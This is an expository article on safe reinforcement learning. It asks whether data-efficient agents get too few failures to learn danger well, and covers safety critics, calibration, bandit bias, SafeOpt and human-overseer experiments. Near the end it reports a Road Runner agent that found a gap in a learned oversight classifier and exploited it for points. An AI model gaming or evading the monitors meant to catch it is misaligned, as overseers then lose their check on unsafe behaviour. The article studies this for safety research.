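# Learning Safety from Few Failures: Do Data-Efficient Agents Avoid Danger Too Well to Understand It?

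## The question and the terms it uses

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn by trial and error where some errors cause harm. An example is a delivery robot in an office building that tried the stairs twice in its first week and fell both times. It now takes the lift. It still sometimes slips on wet floors, but it learned to avoid stairs after only two falls. However, its estimate of how dangerous stairs are still rests on those two attempts, made when it walked badly, and it gets no new evidence because it avoids stairs. The estimate may be far too high. It is also a poor guide to the danger of an icy ramp, which the robot has never tried.

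A system that needs little experience to become competent has few accidents while learning, and it learns about danger from accidents. The question is whether those few accidents teach it enough. Engineers face this question with robots and simulated vehicles. A version of it also arises for language models, which almost never encounter a catastrophic situation in training.

### Reward, cost and a limit on expected cost

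A reinforcement learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The aim, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Because the agent does not start out knowing which actions are good, it has to try some whose results are uncertain, and this exploration can cause harm.

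To keep harm separate from reward, researchers add a second number, the cost, which is positive when something unsafe happens. The standard problem, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lays out, is to maximise expected reward while each expected cost stays within its limit. For a single cost:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) the expected discounted sum of rewards, J_c(π) the same sum for costs, and d the limit. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, and a failure is usually called a "constraint violation".

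The word "expected" means that the constraint applies to the average over many drives, so a single drive can exceed the limit. If each collision counts as 1 and the limit is 1 per drive, a policy that has no collisions in half its drives and two in each of the others satisfies the constraint. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the guarantee is also statistical in industrial plants, so individual violations, such as a temperature above the maximum, remain possible.

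### Learning with and without a world model

Model-free methods learn the policy, or the value of each action, directly from experience. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates model-based methods into two stages. The agent first estimates how the environment responds to actions, then plans with that estimate, which is called the world model. The agent can use the world model to compare the predicted results of several action sequences before each move, or to generate simulated experience for improving its policy.

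Model-based methods are the main way to achieve data efficiency, which means reaching a given level of performance with few interactions with the real system. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy. Murphy also explains that model-based methods usually alternate between model learning and planning, so the half-learned policy determines which data the agent collects next. An agent whose early plans avoid stairs will therefore refine its model of corridors rather than of stairs.

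Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) state in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that an accurate world model requires visits to potentially unsafe states, while avoiding danger perfectly would require knowing all the hazards beforehand. The usual compromise is a cost limit, which must be loose enough to allow exploration and tight enough that the final policy is safe. The severity of this conflict depends on how much a model can infer about states the agent has not visited, and researchers disagree about how much that is.

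A model that predicts well on average can still mislead a planner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. Even a small region where predictions are too favourable can therefore attract the agent. The logged outcomes may then become training data, which can correct the error or, if the data are unrepresentative, reinforce it.

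### Safety models and the data behind them

A safety model is any learned part of the system that predicts failure or its cost, such as a classifier that marks actions as dangerous or a cost predictor inside a world model. A common form is the safety critic, which estimates the future failures or cost that follow from an action in a given state. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train one for a simulated four-legged robot. They label each moment of a run "unsafe" if the run ends in failure within the next H steps and "safe" otherwise. The critic learns to predict this label, and a filter uses its output to adjust the robot's actions slightly towards safety.

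Under this scheme, a single fall produces many unsafe examples, one for nearly every step leading up to it. But these examples all come from the same fall, so a hundred of them are much less useful than a hundred different falls.

The source of the examples matters as much as their number. On-policy data comes from the agent's current behaviour, while off-policy data comes from another source, such as an older policy or a human demonstrator. An early paper on safety critics, *Learning to be Safe* (2020), used a small store of recent experience to keep the critic's training closer to on-policy, because in practice this seemed to give better estimates of failure probability. *FAITH* (2026) instead retains old unsafe and near-unsafe experience, so that the critic still covers those situations after the policy has changed. Both choices are reasonable, since recent data fits the critic to what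 the agent does now but contains the fewest failures to learn from when the agent is improving.

### Calibration and discrimination

A safety model's predictions can be judged on two different properties, calibration and discrimination. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines both for medical risk scores, and the definitions apply unchanged to safety models. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases with a predicted risk of 10% fail. Discrimination is the ability to give failing cases a higher risk than safe ones, whatever the exact figures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5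 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The following figures are invented for the delivery robot, over 10,000 moves since its second fall on the stairs.

| Situation | Moves | Predicted risk of a fall | True risk | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8 |
| Indoor ramp | 1,900 | 1% | 1% | 19 |
| Wet floor | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Stairs | 0 | 75% | 5% | none |
| Icy ramp outside | 0 | 5% | 75% | none |

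On the situations the robot visits, the safety model is perfectly calibrated: it predicts 37 falls and 37 occur. Its AUROC is about 0.82. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the ranking, so the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would then predict 0.37 falls where 37 occur. Van Calster and colleagues show the same effect with a cancer model, where the division would lead doctors to advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the more thorough operation.

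The problem is in the last two rows. The robot fell on both of its attempts at the stairs. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, its estimated risk of falling is (falls + 1) / (attempts + 2), which gives 75%. Eighteen safe climbs would lower the estimate to about 14%, but the robot makes none, so it stays at 75% even though the robot's gait has improved and the true risk is now 5%. The icy ramp gets a low estimate because it resembles the indoor ramp.

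Suppose someone forced the robot to try the stairs and the ice 100 times each. The model would predict 80 falls in total, and 80 would happen, so even here checking the total would reveal no error. But the model would predict 75 falls on the stairs and 5 on the ice, when the reverse is true. Each prediction is off by 70 percentage points, and the log of the robot's 10,000 moves contains no sign of these errors. The 80 falls and 120 safe attempts form 9,600 pairs, of which the model ranks the equivalent of 1,300 correctly, counting ties as half. This gives an AUROC of about 0.14, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A filter that blocks every action with a predicted risk above 20% would block the stairs and allow the ice.

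A physical robot has shown the same pattern. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The usual method trains the safety critic on the actions of a cautious policy, which may never grasp the bag. The critic must then evaluate a different policy that is meant to lift the bag, although its training data included few such actions. A filter built on this critic moved the arm erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. Training on an equal mix of cautious and task-directed behaviour gave fewer violations. The percentage is rough because about ten movements are shown for each method, but the mechanism is the one in the table, where estimates are good along the cautious policy's own path and bad just beside it.

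### Two hypotheses about fast learners

The optimistic view, called the generalisation hypothesis here, is that a data-efficient agent learns more from each failure and applies the lesson to dangers it has not met. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, suggested that a model-based agent could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, by building a good world model in safe regions. They compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain substances that no human has ever been exposed to. A robot that has learned a model of balance and friction on the indoor ramp might predict a fall on ice, provided something in its observations indicates that the surface is slippery. The robot could also simulate falls in its model, where they do no damage.

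The opposing view, which we can call the scarcity hypothesis, is that a quick learner stops failing so early that its safety model never receives the examples it needs. According to the same 2017 paper, this can make human labelling of dangers more expensive. Ju and colleagues describe how unsafe events become infrequent as the policy improves, so the training data shift towards safe samples and the safety critic fits the current stage of training at the expense of the others. A world model does not necessarily solve this problem, because it can simulate falls only as accurately as it has learned how they happen, and it learns that partly from the missing data.

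The two hypotheses contradict each other less than they seem to, because one concerns how much an agent learns from each failure and the other concerns how many failures it has. If an agent has a third as many accidents as a slower learner, it learns more overall if it learns five times as much from each, but less if it learns only twice as much. A comparison at equal numbers of failures will therefore favour the fast learner, while a comparison at equal skill may not. The variety of the failures and the kind of danger also matter. Experience on a dry ramp may help an agent predict the danger of ice, because the same physics applies to both. But experience with corridors won't help it recognise a door that opens onto a lift shaft, because that door looks like every other door.

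### Three errors to keep apart

A safety model that has had too few failures can go wrong in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One is a danger the agent has never encountered, like the icy ramp. The predicted risk is too low because the data contains no evidence of a higher one. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimating future cost as a key cause of constraint violations during training, though such underestimates can also arise in states the agent has visited.

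The stairs are a case of a safe action wrongly feared, where "feared" means that the predicted risk is too high. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a small grid world, an island on which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. Penalties from early failures led a standard agent to give low values to every cell, near the water or not. It moved back and forth between two or three cells close to the start until time ran out. When the researchers supplied each cell's distance to the nearest water, the agent distinguished risky cells from safe ones, explored more of the island and learned the route. The standard agent had generalised much too widely from its failures, so generalisation can hinder learning as well as help it.

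An agent can also forget a danger it once knew. Neural networks tend to lose what their current training data no longer contain, and an agent that avoids a hazard removes it from the data. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. They expect this to preserve calibration and reduce missed dangers. It should help the agent remember, but its effect on calibration is less certain. Training on batches with far more failures than occur in practice tends to raise all predicted risks unless someone corrects for it, even when the agent still ranks the risks correctly.

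These errors also differ in whether experience corrects them. An agent that has underestimated or forgotten a danger finds out when it runs into that danger and has an accident. An overestimate can persist indefinitely, because the agent avoids the trials that would refute it.

### Why the estimate matters when nothing goes wrong

While the robot uses the lift, it is safe regardless of what it has learned about stairs, but only as long as everything else stays the same.

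The task may change so that the robot has to deliver to a floor the lift does not serve. Whether it refuses would then depend on the stale 75% figure. Safety models can transfer between tasks. Mani and colleagues trained one on a simulated task of pressing buttons in the right order, froze it, and found it useful on a different task of reaching a goal. However, their model learned from the agent's experience under many successive policies, not only the final careful one.

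The surroundings may change too. If a corridor closes, the icy ramp may be the only way round, and the robot then has to act on an untested estimate of the ramp's danger. Ju and colleagues note that a single classifier can be overconfident in regions with little data. They train several and give most weight to the pessimistic ones, which guards against unseen dangers but probably also makes the robot treat more safe actions as dangerous.

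Finally, engineers may reuse the safety model on another agent that behaves differently or has a different body. *CrossSafe* (2026) tested this with five robots, training a safety filter on four at a time and testing it on all five. The filter lowered the collision rate from 64.1% of trials to 39.8% on robots from the training set and 49.8% on the one left out. The reduction was therefore about two fifths smaller on the unfamiliar robot.

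## Theory: what can be learned about a danger that is avoided

The delivery robot that still avoids the stairs is an example of the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) studied in people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit even on a cold one. Learners repeat what has worked, so they become biased against options that at first looked worse than they are.

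### How excessive fear survives

Suppose a learner tries an action five times and drops it if its estimated failure rate, failures divided by tries, exceeds 10%. A single failure gives an estimate of 20%, so the learner drops the action if it fails even once. If the true rate is 5%, the learner should keep the action, but it drops it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the true rate is 15%, it should drop the action, but it keeps it with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%.

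Keeping the 15% action is the more likely mistake, but it is temporary. The learner keeps taking the action, fails about once every seven tries, and eventually has enough accidents to push its running estimate above 10%. A learner that has dropped the 5% action doesn't correct its mistake, because it no longer takes the action and so gets no new data about it.

When many learners face the 5% action, their average estimate after five tries is exactly right. About 77% have seen no failure and estimate 0%, and the other 23% estimate 22% on average, which gives 5% overall. The learners at 0% then carry on, meet some failures, and move up to the true 5%. The others have stopped, so their estimates still average 22%, and the average over everyone settles near 9%. This assumes that nobody who carries on drops the action later. If the learners reapply their rule after every further try, any failure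 up to the ninth try makes them quit, so 37% have wrongly given up by then. A second failure by the nineteenth try also makes them quit, which brings the share to about 42%. All the learners count their own failures correctly, so the bias comes entirely from when they stop trying the action.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, which first appeared in 2020, proved that learners can underestimate an option even if they only sample it less after a bad start, rather than avoid it completely. In Denrell's example, a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. If they average above zero, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. A first average of +1 then shrinks to about 0.17 in expectation, because ten new draws dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean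 of the final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end below zero. The bias arises for any distribution of payoffs, provided that better first impressions lead to larger samples, and it fades as the samples grow.

Denrell also considered learners who account for sample size by updating with Bayes' rule from a correct prior. Their beliefs are right on average, but when payoffs and prior both follow a normal distribution, more than half of the learners end up with beliefs below the true average, and a minority with higher beliefs balances them. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, likewise explains how a rational algorithm can show the bias. For example, a fleet of delivery robots could estimate the danger of stairs correctly on average while most of the robots overestimated it.

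The same thing happens in standard machine learning algorithms. In bandit problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that common bandit algorithms underestimate every option's payoff on average, as long as the number of times they sample it depends on its past results. For example, a learner might try two options once each, then try the better one once more, choosing the first in a tie. If both options work 90% of the time, then by their formula the learner's estimate of the first option's failure rate averages 14%, when the true rate is 10%.

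The bias can reverse, though, for the option a learner ends up preferring. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) showed that when a learner chooses an option for its good record, that record tends to be better than the option's true average. If ten actions each fail 10% of the time and a learner tries each of them five times, at least one will almost certainly have a clean record. The learner will pick that action and estimate its risk as zero. An agent can therefore underestimate the risk of what it does for a while, even as it overestimates the risk of much of what it avoids.

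Denrell and March argue that the bias against risky and new options shrinks when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely, or with a worse memory, but that such a learner also stays longer with options that really are bad. A data-efficient agent adapts quickly and remembers well, which on this argument makes it more prone to lasting fear. However, all these results treat the options as separate, so that the only way to learn about the stairs is to climb them. That assumption might not hold for a robot with a world model, which could infer from its improving balance on ramps that the stairs have become safer too.

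Without such an inference, an agent has to retry feared actions now and then to correct its estimates. The delivery robot in the earlier example needed eighteen safe climbs to lower its estimate of the risk on the stairs from 75% to about 14%. At the true risk of 5%, it would fall about once in eighteen climbs on average. If the risk really were 75%, it would fall thirteen or fourteen times, although a sensible robot would give up well before that.

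### Exposure and the price of finding every danger

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, measure how many dangerous tries an agent needs to find all the dangerous actions. They count exposure, the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. If an action injures someone once in a thousand tries, all thousand tries count.

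In the strictest version of their problem, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of causing harm at all. Their algorithm is very simple. It starts with a list of all actions and repeatedly picks one from the list. When an action causes harm, the algorithm strikes it off for good. It never strikes off a perfectly safe action, because such an action never causes harm. An unsafe action stays on the list until its first accident. If its chance of harm per try is μ, that takes 1/μ tries on average. Adding up over the unsafe actions gives the bound:

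expected exposure ≤ sum of 1/μ over all unsafe actions

With three unsafe actions that cause harm with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the bound is 2 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,012 tries, nearly all of them for the rarest harm. But there are at most three accidents, one for each action. An agent that judged the third action after 100 tries would have a 90% chance of having seen no harm from it.

This bound holds however the agent picks its actions, and an agent that never tries anything dangerous meets it trivially, with an exposure of zero. Such an agent also detects nothing. To guarantee detection, Castellano and colleagues have to assume that the agent keeps some minimum chance of picking each action still on the list. They write this minimum as λ divided by the number of actions left, where λ = 1 means that the agent picks uniformly at random. For K actions, of which M are unsafe with a chance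 of harm of at least μ_low, the expected time until the agent has found all the unsafe ones is at most:

(M + (K − M) · ln(M + 1)) / (λ · μ_low)

With ten actions, three of them unsafe, and a lowest chance of harm of 0.001, the limit is about 12,700 rounds for uniform picking. If the agent picks uniformly in only 1% of rounds (λ = 0.01) and otherwise chooses actions it already rates highly, the limit rises to about 1.27 million. The limit goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, and a fast learner that settles on a few good actions is close to that case.

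Detecting unsafe actions is also a more modest goal than estimating their failure rates. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, an earlier version of the same idea, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) emphasised that a finite number of tries is enough for detection if exact rates aren't needed. The elimination algorithm records those rates poorly. If an action is eliminated at its first accident, its recorded failure rate is one divided by the number of tries. Shin and colleagues give the average of that figure as μ · ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the true rate. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average is about 0.7%, seven times too high. An agent that trained its safety model on this record would behave safely but have badly calibrated estimates.

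When designers tolerate some harm, as they must with most physical machines, one accident proves little, because an acceptable action has accidents too. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test instead of dropping an action after its first accident. After each try, the algorithm computes how likely the action's record would be at the tolerated harm rate and at a somewhat lower rate. It drops the action once the record is 1/α times as likely at the tolerated rate as at the lower one, where α caps the chance of wrongly dropping an action whose harm rate is at or below the lower rate. The table applies their bound with α at 5% and the lower rate at half the tolerated one. The last column gives the expected number of accidents in that many tries at the tolerated rate.

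| Tolerated harm rate | Lower rate in the test | Expected tries before dropping an unsafe action, at most | Accidents in that many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 146 | about 15 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,542 | about 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 15,501 | about 15 |

The number of tries grows about a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of accidents hardly changes. In this setting, it takes around fifteen accidents to drop an action that is only just too dangerous, however rare the accidents are. The learner that decided after five tries wrongly dropped the 5% action 23% of the time. The sequential test does so at most 5% of the time, but under the settings in the top row it cannot drop any action before that action's fifth accident. It also never declares an action safe and only leaves it on the list.

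Castellano and colleagues extend the method to agents that move through a sequence of states, where harm may appear several steps after the action that caused it. An action then counts as unsafe if it can cause harm directly or lead to a state in which every available action is unsafe. The algorithm still finds all unsafe actions in finite expected time, but their upper bound on that time grows with the number of state-action pairs and the delay before harm appears. The proof assumes that the learner can start from any state and try any action there. This is possible in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to travel to the top of an icy ramp before it could try an action there.

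### A cost predictor that never saw the harm

Many safe learning systems subtract a penalty from the reward instead of forbidding actions. The penalty is the predicted cost times a weight, which the system raises when the agent does too much harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, October 2026) studies a system of this type. Its policy learns inside a world model that predicts both reward and cost, while the penalty weight, β, is adjusted using the cost measured in the real environment. The paper includes a small counterexample in which this arrangement never becomes safe.

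An agent faces a one-step task with two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. The unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0, so the agent should choose the safe action. But its training data never included the harm, and its cost predictor gives 0 for both actions. Its reward predictor is exact.

1. The policy compares predicted reward minus β times predicted cost. The safe action scores 0 − β · 0 = 0 and the unsafe action scores 1 − β · 0 = 1, so the policy chooses the unsafe action.
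2. The real cost is 1, which is above the limit, so the system raises β by a fixed step.
3. The policy compares the actions again. Since β multiplies a predicted cost of zero, the scores are still 0 and 1.
4. The agent does the same harm again and β goes up again, without end.

The measured cost reveals the violation, but the system uses it only to scale all predicted costs by the same factor, which doesn't show which action to change. In a real task with hundreds of steps, where the measured cost is a total for the whole episode, it is even less specific.

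Even a small predicted cost would break the deadlock. If the predictor gave the unsafe action a cost of 0.01, the policy would switch once β passed 100. With steps of 0.1, that would eventually happen, but only after about a thousand accidents, which would be terrible. Shmueli and Shperberg also point out that the arrangement copes well with uniform error. If the model predicts half the true value of every cost, the policy learns the same thing once the model's estimates of future cost have adjusted to the same scale. The system can therefore tolerate some poor calibration, but the predictor must still give the dangerous action a higher cost than the safe one, because measured cost cannot supply that ranking if it is missing.

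One objection is that the example holds the cost predictor fixed. A real agent that repeatedly took the unsafe action would store the outcomes, retrain the predictor on them, and probably learn. The deadlock lasts only while the predictor fails to predict the harm. This may happen because the event is so rare that harmless data dominate the training, or because nothing in the agent's observations distinguishes the dangerous case. The example therefore applies mainly to harms that are rare or hard to recognise, and much less to frequent ones.

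Under the same updating rule, this agent retests an excessive fear if the limit allows some harm, but not if the limit is zero. Suppose the predictor gives the stairs a cost of 1 when the true cost is 0, the stairs have a reward of 1 and the lift a reward of 0, and β starts at 2. The robot takes the lift and does no harm. If the limit is zero, the measured cost equals the limit, so β stays at 2 and the robot never tries the stairs. If the limit is 0.1, the measured cost is below it, so β gradually falls. Once β is below 1, the stairs score higher than the lift, and the robot climbs them and can discover that the predicted cost was wrong.

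### Risk that changes smoothly

Some assumptions let an agent learn about danger with few failures or none. The best developed is that similar actions have similar risks. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presented SafeOpt, an algorithm based on this assumption, and applied it to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt the patient.

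SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the user knows is safe, a numerical measure of safety that must stay above a threshold, and a limit on how quickly this measure can change from one setting to the next. Suppose the delivery robot has crossed a 5° ramp with a stability margin of 10 points, and it falls if the margin drops below zero. If the margin can shrink by at most 2 points per degree, every ramp up to 10° must be safe. The robot then tries 10° and measures a margin of 6, so ramps up to 13° must be safe too, and it repeats this process to reach steeper ramps. Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the measured value. From the settings it has certified as safe, it picks out those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a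 probability the user chooses in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting.

The robot can do this without falling because its measurements are graded. When its margin shrinks from 10 to 6, it gets evidence about falling even though it has not fallen. If it could record only whether it fell, it could not learn from a hundred safe crossings how close it had come to falling.

SafeOpt cannot certify safe actions that lie beyond a gap. Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm with the same measurement accuracy can certify a setting without reaching it through a chain of certified ones. The robot could not certify a staircase by testing a series of slightly steeper ramps, so it would still take the lift.

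The guarantee also depends on where the limit on change comes from. If the margin really shrinks by 4 points per degree, the robot that assumed 2 will try the 10° ramp and fall. If it cautiously assumes 8, it can certify only 6.25°. *PACSBO* (2024) describes this dilemma for SafeOpt, whose confidence intervals rely on a bound on the unknown function's norm in a certain function space, a measure of its smoothness. Setting the bound too high can make the algorithm overcautious, and setting it too low can lead to unsafe exploration.

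In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, as far as they could find, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretically valid confidence interval with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which voids the guarantee. They argue that engineers currently cannot derive the required norm bound from what they usually know about a machine. In their simulations, a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) also reports that applications use such rules of thumb, but adds that they produce cautious behaviour and may work well in practice.

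Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety only on the maximum rate of change, as in the ramp example, and a limit on measurement noise. They think engineers can get that rate from physics or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), however, considers the rate about as hard to estimate as the norm. It also mentions earlier work in which the norm of a fitted function came out below the true one. Underestimating the norm is the dangerous error, and data from places where nothing goes wrong may well lead to it, since a function can change slowly there and sharply elsewhere. The 2025 paper's algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm and comes with a safety proof.

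The appeal to physics is reasonable for tuning a few settings on a well-understood machine, but it is much weaker for a robot that sees through a camera, because of two nearly identical images, one can show a door to an office and the other a door to a lift shaft.

### Hazards the designers can name

Sometimes the designers know which states are harmful, but nobody knows which actions lead to them. For example, the designers might specify that a body tilt above 45° counts as a fall. The robot then doesn't have to fall to learn what a fall is. It needs a model of how its movements change its tilt, and it can learn much of that while upright. This is the strongest case for the generalisation hypothesis. It would also resolve the two-action counterexample, provided the world model predicted that the unsafe action led to the state specified as harmful.

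The burden now falls on the model's predictions of what happens next, and Shmueli and Shperberg's mathematics gives an idea of how heavy it is. They bound the difference between the real and the imagined cost of a policy over 14 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99:

difference ≤ 13.1 · ε_c + 83.2 · c_max · ε_P

Here ε_c is the average error in predicted cost, c_max the largest cost possible in one step, and ε_P the average error in the predicted probabilities of the next state. Identifying the hazards perfectly makes ε_c zero. But if ε_P is as large as 0.16, the second term alone exceeds 13.1 · c_max, the largest difference any model could produce, so the bound guarantees nothing. Shmueli and Shperberg could not establish a useful value of ε_P from their logged data. A model can do far better than this worst case, but in their benchmark runs the imagined cost was usually too low.

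Both errors are averages over the states the real system visits, so a robot that takes the lift can have a model that passes this check perfectly but is wrong about the stairs.

What the robot learns under safe conditions must also hold near the hazard. A gripping wheel behaves predictably until it starts to slide, when different rules apply. A robot that has never slid has no data on those rules, even if its designers have told it precisely what counts as a crash.

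### A mentor who can be asked

An agent can also rely on someone else's knowledge of danger. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation in each round and may ask a mentor what to do. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, because a single catastrophe ends everything. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

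Their first, discouraging result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking in a fixed share of all rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is because the right action in one kind of situation may have nothing to do with the right action in another. If the agent asks about only a few of many kinds, it has to guess in the rest.

Better results are possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn by standard methods, and if advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut and co-authors give an algorithm for this case that does not need to fail in order to learn. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help goes to zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

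Both conditions can fail in practice. The agent may not notice that a situation is unfamiliar, and the mentor may not know the danger, especially when the machine and the place are both new. Even when both conditions hold, the agent learns what the mentor would do but not how dangerous the alternatives are. A robot that always follows advice to take the lift may be safe without ever finding out whether the risk on the stairs is 5% or 75%.

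### Pessimism about the unknown

Without a mentor, the agent can treat whatever it doesn't know as dangerous. Shmueli and Shperberg mention LAMBDA, a method that uses its world model's uncertainty to stay pessimistic about cost. In general, such an agent considers several models that fit its data and judges an action by one of their worse predictions. If the models disagree about the icy ramp, the agent stays away from it.

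This works only if the models disagree. Suppose the agent in the two-action counterexample had five cost predictors instead of one, all trained on the same harmless data. All five could predict a cost of zero for the unsafe action, so the worst prediction would also be zero. Pessimism needs a starting assumption that untried actions are dangerous, and training on harmless data about other actions must not weaken that assumption.

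Even then, the agent must already know of a safe action. Suppose it has tried neither action in the counterexample and assumes a cost of 1 for each. The safe action scores 0 − β and the unsafe one 1 − β, so the agent still picks the unsafe action, whatever the weight β. A weight above 1 makes it choose correctly only if it already knows that the safe action has zero cost. SafeOpt meets this need by requiring a known safe starting point.

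Where these conditions hold, pessimism prevents accidents from unknown dangers without the agent having to fail even once. It also makes the hot stove effect worse, because the agent can start avoiding something without a bad experience. A pessimistic robot would avoid stairs without ever having fallen on them, and it would keep avoiding them unless its experience elsewhere carried over to stairs.

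## Experiments with a human overseer: scarce examples and forgotten dangers

A mentor who advises the agent can also veto its actions. If a person watches the agent and stops a dangerous action just before it happens, the safety model gets an example of danger without an accident and without adding to the agent's exposure. The number of examples depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous while the person is watching. A fast learner soon stops making such attempts, so the person may have to watch for a very long time to collect enough examples. Saunders and colleagues described and quantified this problem in 2017.

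### Three games and a classifier

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe, meaning an outcome that the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so they chose one outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level. The agent can avoid each forbidden outcome at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognise the danger and did not need to play well.

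The experiment had three steps:

1. Two of the authors acted as overseers and watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something forbidden, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these decisions to predict which actions the overseer would block. They set its cut-off low enough to catch dangerous actions reliably, at the price of blocking some safe ones.
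3. The game returned to full speed, and the classifier replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by the classifier caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but remained well above zero. The Pong classifier also worked without retraining on agents with other network designs, on an agent with a different learning algorithm, and even on an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

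The first Road Runner classifier had failed badly. Agents in this game tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of dying, and deaths stayed rare for most of the run. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier did not block this, presumably because a bird at the top of the screen looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level of the unsupervised agent.

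The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Evidently, a handful of wrong labels can do a lot of harm when dangerous examples are few. The failure's late appearance is also worrying, because a test on held-out frames from the overseer's 4.5 hours could hardly have revealed a trick the agent had not yet learned. Since the trick earned points, training pushed the agent towards the gap in the classifier, much as a planner drifts towards actions whose outcomes its world model predicts too favourably.

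### The price of a rare danger

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per label × observations per dangerous observation × dangerous examples needed

In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was dangerous, and 120 dangerous examples were enough to train the classifier. The overseer's total time is therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

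After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous. If the agent had been this careful from the start, perhaps because it had practised on a similar game, the overseer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to teach a classifier one very simple danger. This is about 110 days of nonstop work, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

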